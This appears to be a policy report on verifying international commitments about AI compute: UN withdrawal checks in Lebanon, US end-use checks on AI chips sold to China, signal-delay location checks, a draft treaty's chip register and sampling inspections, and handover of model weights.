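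Three military officers, working with an interpreter and security staff, obtained maps of former Syrian positions from the Syrian army and compared them with maps from the Lebanese army. They also consulted foreign defence attachés in Beirut. They then visited 133 positions, recording each location by GPS and taking more than 600 photographs. Annan (2005) sent their report to the Council in his *Letter dated 23 May 2005 from the Secretary-General*.

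The troops had already gone, so the team could not count them leaving and could only look for any who remained. Near Deir Al-Ashayr it found a Syrian battalion in a place that both armies' maps apparently put in Lebanon. Its commander claimed the place was in Syria. The two governments had never agreed on the border, so the team reported that it could not tell which country the soldiers were in.

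The team reached a firmer conclusion about soldiers than about intelligence agents. It concluded "to the best of its ability" that Syria's troops and military equipment had fully left, with the battalion as a possible exception. It found all the known intelligence offices empty, but agents can work in plain clothes from an ordinary flat. It therefore said only that no Syrian military intelligence staff remained "in known locations or in military uniform", and that it could not be certain the whole intelligence apparatus had gone.

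The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Confirms the Pullout of Syrian Troops* noted that Syria had wanted a clearer endorsement. The UN team advised against a larger mission because more officers would only visit the same places and still could not rule out hidden agents. That was sensible, since a larger mission would have cost the UN more without providing that assurance.

The report's one serious flaw is that its conclusion omits a refusal of access. On 4 May, an armed Palestinian guard at Qoussaya, in the Bekaa valley, turned the team away and fired warning shots. The body of the report states that the team could not verify Syria's withdrawal from there, but the conclusion mentions only Deir Al-Ashayr as a possible exception. Observers should repeat every refusal of access next to the finding it affects.

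A sound finding on the crates on the quay might read: "We counted sixty crates and opened ten, which contained the declared items. We did not watch the packing or search any site that was not on the list." A host could not honestly present that as proof that it had given up everything.

### When a partial check is worth having

Strict terms may lead a host to reject the deal, which leaves the dangerous assets where they are. If Washington had insisted on inspecting the missiles on the dock in 1962, Castro's refusal could have prevented any count. Partial systems can also grow, and Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles.

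Negotiators can compromise on many details, including the team's size and who drives it, but they should be much more reluctant to give up the baseline count or the rule on refused access. A team sent later cannot count assets that the host has already moved or destroyed.

A partial check, which covers only the declared items, is worth having if removing those items makes people safer whatever remains, as it did with Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It is worth much less if a small hidden remainder could do nearly as much harm as the whole stock. It can be harmful if governments treat it as complete and stop looking, as nearly happened in Iraq in 1995. Before accepting a partial check, negotiators should ask what their governments would give up in response to a good report on the declared items alone. If that includes their last means of pressure, they should hold out for a fuller check.

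## Checking exported AI chips in the country that holds them

The United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips but licenses some sales, and it wants to know where the chips are afterwards. Its established method is the *end-use check*, in which an American official visits a foreign company to see whether a US product is there and how the company is using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs these checks for many kinds of goods. The company that bought the chips is the holder, and its government is the host state, which can keep the official out.

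### From shipping record to site visit

BIS makes some checks before an export, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and others after the goods have arrived, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) sets out the process in five steps:

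1. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and asks for approval to check them.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and American officials arrange a date with them.
3. An export control officer or another US official visits the site, tries to account for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result within five days and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
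5. After a bad or incomplete result, the analyst puts the company on a watch list and either opens an investigative lead or nominates the company for a public list.

A check is *favourable* if the company is using the goods as its licence allows and *unfavourable* if there are signs of a violation. It is *unverified*, rather than unfavourable, if the officer could not complete it, for example because the company refused access. Of 676 checks connected with Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavourable and 94 were unverified.

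The auditors found that analysts chose their targets inconsistently. One looked at shipments 12 months old and another went back as far as five years, and none had carried out a risk assessment.

Even a well-chosen check starts from a shipping record, so it can confirm that record but can't establish that the records are complete. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. An officer visiting a licensed buyer would be unlikely to find any of the smuggled chips.

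### Waiting for Beijing

In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for visits to Chinese buyers (Commerce Department, *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion*, 2004). The agreement is classified, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, but a critical report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) describes some of its terms.

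According to the committee, BIS must request a visit to a Chinese buyer within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries it has up to five years to make a check. Each request then needs China's approval. The committee also writes that the agreement allows only one full-time export control officer in China, although it counts two working there. Between 2016 and 2021, while about 4,000 licences were active, they made an average of 55 checks a year.

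Before many controlled goods worth more than $50,000 leave the United States, the exporter also has to ask the Chinese buyer for an end-user statement from the ministry. The ministry therefore vouches for some of the buyers that American officers later need its help to visit. Former BIS officials say the ministry has a history of obstructing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

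Any rules on who attends a visit are in the classified text, so it is unclear whether ministry officials have a right to attend. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said checks authorised by China can lack transparency, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* (2022).

Committee staff obtained data showing that more than 100 days can pass between a request and the visit. A state facing a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty has about five days. In 100 days a company could bring diverted servers back from another building, and the officer would find everything in place.

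Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at BIS, told the Senate that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. The South China Morning Post reported that the reasons given for refusing or postponing checks included Covid-19 controls and conflicting schedules.

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for these delays. A government now has 60 days from a request to allow the check. After that, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licensing exemptions to sell to it and must keep fuller records. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods much more severely. This second step applies when the check failed because the host government did not cooperate, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers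 Unverified and Entity Lists*. A company that is willing to be checked can therefore lose American suppliers within about four months because its government did not cooperate.

The policy is harsh on such companies, but it gives them a strong reason to press their government to allow a visit. On the day it announced the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Within two months the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, said that China's behaviour had improved. Kurland testified that officers completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the announcement.

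The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong together. Its figures cover exports of every kind, most of them much less sensitive than AI chips.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment checks | Checks per 100,000 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 5.4 |
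| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 9.7 |

According to Kurland, China allowed no checks in 2021, but the auditors counted 84 for that year. The discrepancy may be because BIS has a separate officer in Hong Kong.

BIS caused some of the gaps itself. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in its computer system and that nobody had carried out 23 of them. They blamed poor supervision at BIS, whose managers learned of the problem from the audit. In 13 other cases with bad or incomplete results, analysts had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

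BIS also has few people to make the checks. Kurland counted 11 export control officers in nine places, two of them in Beijing. In 2023 BIS made a record of more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries. At a hearing in February 2026, Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House, still put the number of officers at 11. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, said at the hearing that his resources were "spread thin", though Congress had recently given BIS more money.

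### Selling chips to China under the 2026 rule

Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse these licences. The American exporter makes most of the required promises, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The buyer supplies its procedures for screening *remote users*, who use the chips over the internet, and an independent laboratory tests the product in the United States before export.

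| What the application must cover | Main source of evidence | What US officials can check without entering China |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is within the limits | Independent US laboratory | The chip itself |
| Total computing power sold to China is less than half of that sold for use in the United States | Exporter's sales records | The records |
| The buyer keeps prohibited remote users out | Buyer's written procedures | The documents, but not whether staff follow them |
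| The buyer's site is physically secure | Exporter's description | Very little |
| The chips will not go to a prohibited military user | Exporter's inquiries | Company records and intelligence reports |

The laboratory's test is the strongest evidence on the list, but it shows only what the chip can do. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that verifying intended use inside China is "structurally very difficult". A buyer can redirect chips after import, and a shell company can conceal who benefits from them. China's policy of combining civilian and military research also blurs the distinction between civilian and military use that the rule depends on.

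Some researchers estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million H200s. If these went to data centres holding 10,000 each, they would fill about 100 sites, and BIS could visit them all in a year at the pace it reached after October 2022. Its officers could count the servers but would learn little about who was renting them or what software was running.

The number actually sold also depends on Beijing. In January Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. Tang and Tran describe later reports that China was approving some imports if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. If Chinese companies need fewer American products, the threat of Entity List restrictions will give Beijing less reason to admit inspectors.

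### Timing a chip's reply

A location check by signal delay does not require a visit. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, includes the method among those that could be working within about a year. A typical check would go like this:

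1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms the signature and records how long the round trip took.
4. The verifier multiplies half that time by the speed of light to get the greatest possible distance.

Suppose an American company has sold chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, about 130 kilometres from a trusted server in Dubai. The server sends a signal to one chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, and light covers about 600 kilometres in that time, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Dubai. China is more than 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The check therefore rules out China, but it cannot on its own rule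 out southern Iran.

The radius is much larger than the real distance because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, often by indirect routes, and the chip needs time to sign. The 260-kilometre round trip would take 1.3 milliseconds in a straight fibre cable. If the verifier knows that signing always takes at least 1 millisecond, it can subtract that and reduce the radius to 450 kilometres. A second server elsewhere would narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of both. Experts in a working group that Tang and Tran consulted described early versions as accurate to a few hundred miles.

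A smuggler cannot make a chip in China seem closer than it is by putting a relay computer in Dubai, because the random number still has to travel to the key and back. Delays can only make the chip seem further away. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because a chip in Abu Dhabi with a poor connection would also reply slowly.

Strictly, the check locates the chip's key, so if someone managed to extract the key and load it into a computer in Dubai, that computer could answer while the chip worked in China. Avellar notes that the check also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. She suggests using the check as a first screen and following up anomalies with a visit or a live video tour directed by an auditor. Video costs less than a visit, but the holder could stage it or fake it with AI.

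A location check cannot identify who is using a chip or for what purpose, because a company in China can rent a chip in another country over the internet. The check may not reveal who owns the chip either. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China require a licence, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The guidance let companies keep operating chips they had already bought. Those chips could pass every location check despite having a Chinese owner.

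Location checks based on signal delay are most useful for chips sold to one country and at risk of diversion to another. In March 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal, American prosecutors charged people linked to a large server manufacturer with sending billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China through Southeast Asia. A location check might have exposed such a diversion once someone in China connected the servers to the internet. It would reveal much less about chips sold legally to China, because it only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which can contain both a civilian data centre and a military laboratory.

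NVIDIA has developed software that can report which country a chip is operating in. In February 2026 it appeared to work only on the company's Blackwell generation. It therefore apparently did not cover the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation and was the best NVIDIA chip that the January rule had opened to China.

Congress may require such features. The Chip Security Act, which would set standards for verification built into the hardware, had passed committee by July 2026. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services that rent out computing power.

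### Auditors at the data centre

Avellar suggests that private auditors could do some of the checking that BIS lacks the staff to do, although the United States has no system for accrediting them. The closest working examples are in the Gulf, where G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, uses American chips under its Assurance Compute Framework, a set of controls developed with the US and Emirati governments. Alvarez & Marsal report that the US government has validated the secure environment underlying the framework and that BIS has called the framework a model for future licence conditions.

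The firm has a stake in this account. It discloses that its team helped design and build G42's secure environment while working for another company. It is now the outside security consultant for an American-supplied supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and the Commerce Department has approved it for that role. Its paper recommends making such consultants a regular part of export licensing, which would bring more work to firms like this one.

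For large licensed sites, the paper proposes screening every user, including remote ones, and keeping custody records for the hardware from purchase onwards. Staff would recheck the inventory periodically, and an independent body would monitor compliance continuously and report to the licensing authority. Its auditors could learn far more about how a company uses its chips than an officer who visits for a day. Their independence would depend on who hires and can dismiss them, and the paper does not settle the rules on conflicts of interest.

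The paper's evidence that the approach works is that G42 and KAUST have built fast computers and capable AI models under these controls. This shows that a project can succeed under strict controls, but it doesn't show that the controls would catch a diversion. One of the G42 machines cited is in Buffalo, New York, where American officials can inspect without a foreign government's permission. The paper also acknowledges that both projects had support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences, which few other buyers can expect.

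### What buyers fear

Location signals and audits give a foreign government information about a country's computers. Tang and Tran warn that stricter conditions increase buyers' counterintelligence concerns and encourage them to rely on computing power under their own control. A complete list of chip locations would also show an enemy where a country's largest data centres are, much as a list of Iran's surviving uranium stores would show where the uranium is. Monitoring what the chips compute is more intrusive because it requires detailed records of customers' activity, including that of researchers and businesses with nothing to hide.

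Some buyers may also suspect that a chip able to report its location could be shut down remotely. NVIDIA has said that its software is not a "kill switch" and does not let the company disable a chip. But the sponsor of the Chip Security Act has described a future in which controlled chips run on revocable, time-limited licences, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The current bill does not provide for such licences.

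Access to American technology can end suddenly. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models. The company could not reliably identify every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers the same day. The directive concerned models used through the cloud, and Anthropic had begun to restore access by July. A government buying chips could still reasonably ask for a guarantee that nobody abroad can switch them off.

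Part of the resentment arises because export controls require only the buyer to account for its chips. A treaty register of chips could require both sides to report, much as the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factories under the INF Treaty.

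## A proposed treaty procedure for gathering AI chips under monitoring

American end-use checks cover chips that one country has sold to another. A treaty limiting AI development would also have to cover chips that states bought or made for themselves. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would halt the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

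Article V of the draft sets out how states would gather their AI chips in places where other states can monitor them. Each state's own authorities would find and move the chips while the other parties watched. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership, if inspectors could monitor it. Smaller clusters might have to move to larger sites, and their owners would then use them remotely. A technical body under an Executive Council would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. The council would initially consist of the United States and China.

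### Sixteen chips

Article V applies to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, have a fast connection between them or work together over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed this limit if they were in the same building, but two would not.

The figure of 16 H100 chips was chosen to fit the draft's limits on *training runs*, the computations that create or modify a model. The draft would ban runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, a realistic rate, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

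A numerical threshold would avoid disputes like the one in 1962 over whether light bombers counted as offensive weapons. It would also apply to any chips that could train or run AI, whatever their owner called them. South Africa, by contrast, could keep Koevoet in service in Namibia partly because it was nominally a police unit.

The threshold would miss items too small to attract attention, like the tactical warheads in Cuba. Eight separate clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 operations in three months if they trained one model together without losing speed. Article V forbids owners to network small clusters for this purpose, but observers would first have to know that the clusters existed. Training across separate sites is advancing, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents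 at ordinary internet speeds.

### The first 120 days

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its covered clusters, gather them in declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and any serial numbers. The state would update it at least every 90 days.

Iraq had only 15 days to declare its weapons in 1991, and Syria had a few weeks in 2013. More time would help an honest government avoid mistakes, and the regular updates would give it a routine way to correct them. Neither would make a government declare chips it wanted to hide. Article V also has no amnesty for late corrections, though one might have helped in Iraq. The paper does suggest that governments buy chips from owners who come forward, or offer those owners cheap electricity at a monitored site.

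The 120-day deadline is probably unrealistic for small clusters. The proposal's timetable, in an appendix, allows until the second year to register clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. If many states missed the deadline for innocent reasons, a state that was stalling would be harder to recognise. The proposal lists separate deadlines for different cluster sizes as an alternative, with the warning that these might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

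Article V also does not guarantee a checked baseline before the chips move, because the register is not due until the end of the same 120 days in which they are moved. The appendix partly fills this gap by sending domestic authorities and international inspectors to major data centres on the first day to prevent chip smuggling. At smaller sites, observers might not see the chips until they are on a lorry. Negotiators could fix this by requiring a joint list of serial numbers before anyone disconnects a server.

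Observers would accompany the domestic authorities on inspections and transfers, check their documents and inventories, and have access to transport hubs. This would cover the road journey, which was the weakest part of the chain of custody in Syria. It would not solve the problem UN teams had in southern Angola, where the host flew them to the sites. Domestic officials would decide which buildings to search, so they could protect a secret cluster by never taking the observers there.

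Scher and colleagues concede that gathering the chips may not give enough assurance if a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". They rely on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections for further assurance.

### Moving and destroying chips

Under Article V, the technical body "may require" chain-of-custody records for transfers. Negotiators should make these records compulsory, because each H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025 and someone could remove several from a server without changing the number of crates. The records would need to list individual serial numbers, and observers should seal the crates, which Article V does not mention. Even a cooperative host can lose items in storage, as Syria did with 75 cylinders near Aleppo.

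Any later transfer would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch it. For transfers abroad, the sending and receiving states would both have to coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. Unless inspectors attended, a state moving chips between its own sites would write both the packing list and the receipt, as the Soviet Union did in 1962.

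A state could move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards. Some exception is necessary, since a fire or an air raid would not leave 14 days to act, but observers would struggle to test a claim of danger, as they did in Syria and Iran. The technical body would later check that the transfer had happened as reported. A fresh count of serial numbers at the destination could settle most doubts if all the chips had arrived.

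Article V's rule on destruction addresses what went wrong in Iraq in 1991. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction, and no state could destroy chips without oversight. A government that destroyed 1,000 chips in secret would therefore still have to account for them. But the evidence would still be lost, and crushed chips might leave much less to match against a register than Iraq's numbered missile engines did.

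### Checking the register by sample

Inspectors could test a large register without examining every chip. Suppose that a share *f* of the registered chips is missing. One check of a randomly chosen entry has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that *n* checks all do so is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the inspectors have this chance of finding at least one missing chip:

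1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For a register of 100,000 chips, the formula gives these results. The last row accounts for inspectors not checking the same chip twice, which matters when the sample is large.

| Chips missing | Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 17 | 0.017% | about 16,000 |

A sample of 300 chips is a good test for large losses. But 17 missing H100s are just enough to form a covered cluster, and to find a loss that small, inspectors would have to check about one chip in six.

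The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If the holder replaced missing chips with dummies that passed half the checks, 300 checks would detect a 1% loss only 78% of the time. The holder could also bring in chips from another site for the visit. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing entries at short notice, visiting several sites on the same day and comparing serial numbers. One missing chip might be a clerical error, like the forty-third bomber on the Soviet shipping records in 1962, so inspectors would next count every chip at that site.

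Inspectors who sample a register cannot find chips that were never registered, however large the sample, just as checks on Syria's declared chemicals could not reveal its hidden bombs.

### Looking for unregistered chips

A search for unregistered chips would start with incomplete public records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large facilities.

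*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on the chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a state could spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings.

Chip designers, server makers and distributors could provide lists of buyers for investigators to compare with the register. These sales records could serve the same purpose as the Soviet Union's delivery data did for Iraq's imported missiles. They would be less independent for chips made in China by Chinese companies. Investigators would also need to trace smuggled chips beyond the first buyer. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. Inspectors should ask for more, because the sales data may provide the only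 starting figure that does not come from the state under inspection.

**Satellite images and power use.** A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four below that size. Electricity records can also reveal a large, constant load, but outsiders need the utility's cooperation to see them, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The draft suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre.

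The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the draft's timetable. The description of the smallest cluster follows from the size of a standard server.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | What outsiders might notice | When the draft expects states to register it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Cooling towers or large chillers; a load of at least 10 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket; about 1 megawatt | Day 10 |
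| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
| 16 | Two servers in a room | Year 2 |

The target for day 10 is ambitious, because satellites become unreliable for finding clusters well before they shrink to 1,000 H100-equivalents. States would have to rely on sales records and on people who had built or maintained the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked hard to hide it.

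Hiding a cluster that large would be difficult, though, and some proposed hiding places look poor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers 100,000 H100-equivalents in capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but technicians could not easily reach broken connections. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Building the capsules and laying their cables would also attract attention. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

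**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Many people build and run data centres, including engineers, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, and inspectors could compare their accounts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect the witness from foreign inspectors, but it would also mean that an official from the witness's own country was present.

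The draft treaty offers whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher also suggests rewards, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as ready to use but uncertain, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. In Iraq, a general's defection in 1995 led the government to disclose far more than it had before, but inspectors could not have planned for the defection.

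### A veto over inspections

Challenge inspections would be the most direct way to test a tip about an undeclared site. Under Article X of the draft, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and officials from another party could inspect people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Those terms are much stricter than the chemical weapons treaty's, which let private cars leave without inspection.

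The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of acceptable people. The procedure would work best against smaller countries, even though the authors expect suspicion to be strongest between the two largest powers.

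The proposal's argument for this arrangement is that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that neither is likely to join one that could force it to open its most secret buildings. Both would also keep their own intelligence programmes and receive everything the technical body learned. A government whose request was blocked could raise a formal dispute, impose sanctions or withdraw.

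These remedies have some value, but they would turn a question about one building into a crisis over the whole treaty. Denying the inspected state a vote on its own inspection would be better. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which considerably protects governments against harassment. Washington and Beijing might still refuse to give up the vote, and a formal right to inspect might achieve little anyway. Scher notes that no state has ever used the challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty.

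The limit of 20 a year would need to be negotiated. At that rate, visiting the more than 100 suspected sites in Syria would take at least five years. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the two sides in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks wanted different numbers of inspections, and each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. They did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

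### What works now and what needs years

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Remote monitoring is much less mature, especially for use against a state that holds the chips and may try to defeat it. The estimates below assume that companies and governments make a serious effort.

| Method | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
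| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Possible now | Scher and Thiergart |
| A chip registry | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Ansari |
| Location checks by signal delay | The software version needs engineering but no fundamental research | Ansari |
| Secure remote monitoring of chips | Two to five years to develop, then one to two years to retrofit chips that states are already tracking | Scher and colleagues |
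| Chips that reliably count their own operations | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely | Ansari |

Harack and colleagues are similarly optimistic about rules for AI in data centres. They think states could verify compliance within a few years if they built special monitoring hardware and a computing centre that both sides trust.

Ansari argues that the hardware only has to be tamper-evident, not unbreakable, so that a state attacking its own chips would leave traces for inspectors to find. A well-equipped government laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this thousands of times would be impractical. One design seals a monitoring processor in an enclosure that erases the processor's secret keys if someone breaks in. Inspectors could then look for damaged enclosures and for chips that no longer respond correctly.

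A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run without leaving any sign of a break-in. Inspectors might examine sample chips from each batch, but they could not check every part of the circuit, which is also true of digital warhead detectors.

Features built into new hardware would not help to find existing chips, which lack them. An owner who wanted to hide those chips could decline any software update that reported their location.

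### Cost and secrecy

One objection is that the procedure would burden thousands of businesses and universities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. Many contain no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

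Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but reply that relatively few facilities house most AI chips, so inspectors could cover most of them quickly. Owners could also keep their chips and go on running existing models. This is a fair answer on the cost of monitoring, but companies would probably lose much more from the treaty's ban on large training runs. That loss is separate from whether states could verify the gathering of chips.

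Secrecy is a harder problem, because armies and intelligence agencies have large computing centres and will not want foreigners inside. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at such sites, but these are the places where a government could most easily run a forbidden project. The automated equipment would have to make up for the reduced access, and it is not yet secure enough.

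Like other records of chip locations, the register could also serve as a list of targets. The technical body would have to pass everything it knew to Washington and Beijing, and Article XII would allow any party, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware in a country it believed was developing superintelligence. Gathering the chips would also make them easier to disable, which the proposal lists as an advantage. A smaller state might see that as a reason to keep some chips off the register.

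The authors think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, so the register would reveal little new about them, but this does not address smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification system could also serve as a weapon. The draft would instead let one state attack before the Executive Council reviewed its decision. Requiring prior approval would make registration less dangerous but would slow the response to a real violation.

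### Is the threshold too low?

A limit of 16 chips may be too low to enforce. The authors expect clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start regulating clusters at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The case for a low limit is that even small clusters can reach the banned 10^24 operations. At the rate the authors assume, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days and 100 would take about four months. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that trend has continued since they wrote, a run of 10^24 operations could now produce a model about as capable as one that needed 3 × 10^24 in 2025, the amount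 the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

Even a limit of 16 chips may be too high to stop research into those better methods. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size, so the draft adds separate restrictions on research.

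A reasonable compromise would be to keep the legal limit at 16 but promise international assurance only for larger clusters. Most universities and companies would probably register their chips because the law required it, and domestic police could look for those that did not. The observers could then report the size above which they had searched. That size would have to fall as training became more efficient.

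A partial check would still be useful because the harm a state can do with hidden chips depends heavily on how many it has. With 100 hidden chips, it would need nearly four months for a run that 10,000 could finish in little more than a day. The same reasoning does not apply to model weights, because one hidden copy is as useful as the original.

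## Handing over or deleting AI model weights

A state that sends a file of model weights abroad still has the original, whereas Cuba had eight fewer missiles after a Soviet freighter sailed away with eight on deck.

Copying is also quick. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 13 minutes. If observers lose sight of a server for that long, they cannot determine whether the weights were copied by measuring again, as they could check a uranium cylinder for missing material.

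An agreement on weights could include four different promises, and observers can check some of them much better than others:

- The receiver got the right model. Observers can check this fairly well now, if they can also question the model that the sender uses.
- The sender kept no copy. Observers can show that particular machines are empty, but not that no copy exists.
- The weights stay in one place. Observers can make a large leak slow and risky, but only from the day they start guarding the place.
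- The receiver uses the weights only as agreed. Observers could eventually check what a monitored data centre computes, but they would still struggle to judge the purpose.

### Receiving the right model

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string, often 256 bits long, calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A sender can register a model's hash when the parties sign the agreement, without revealing the weights. On delivery, the receiver recalculates the hash, and a match shows that the delivered file is identical to the registered one.

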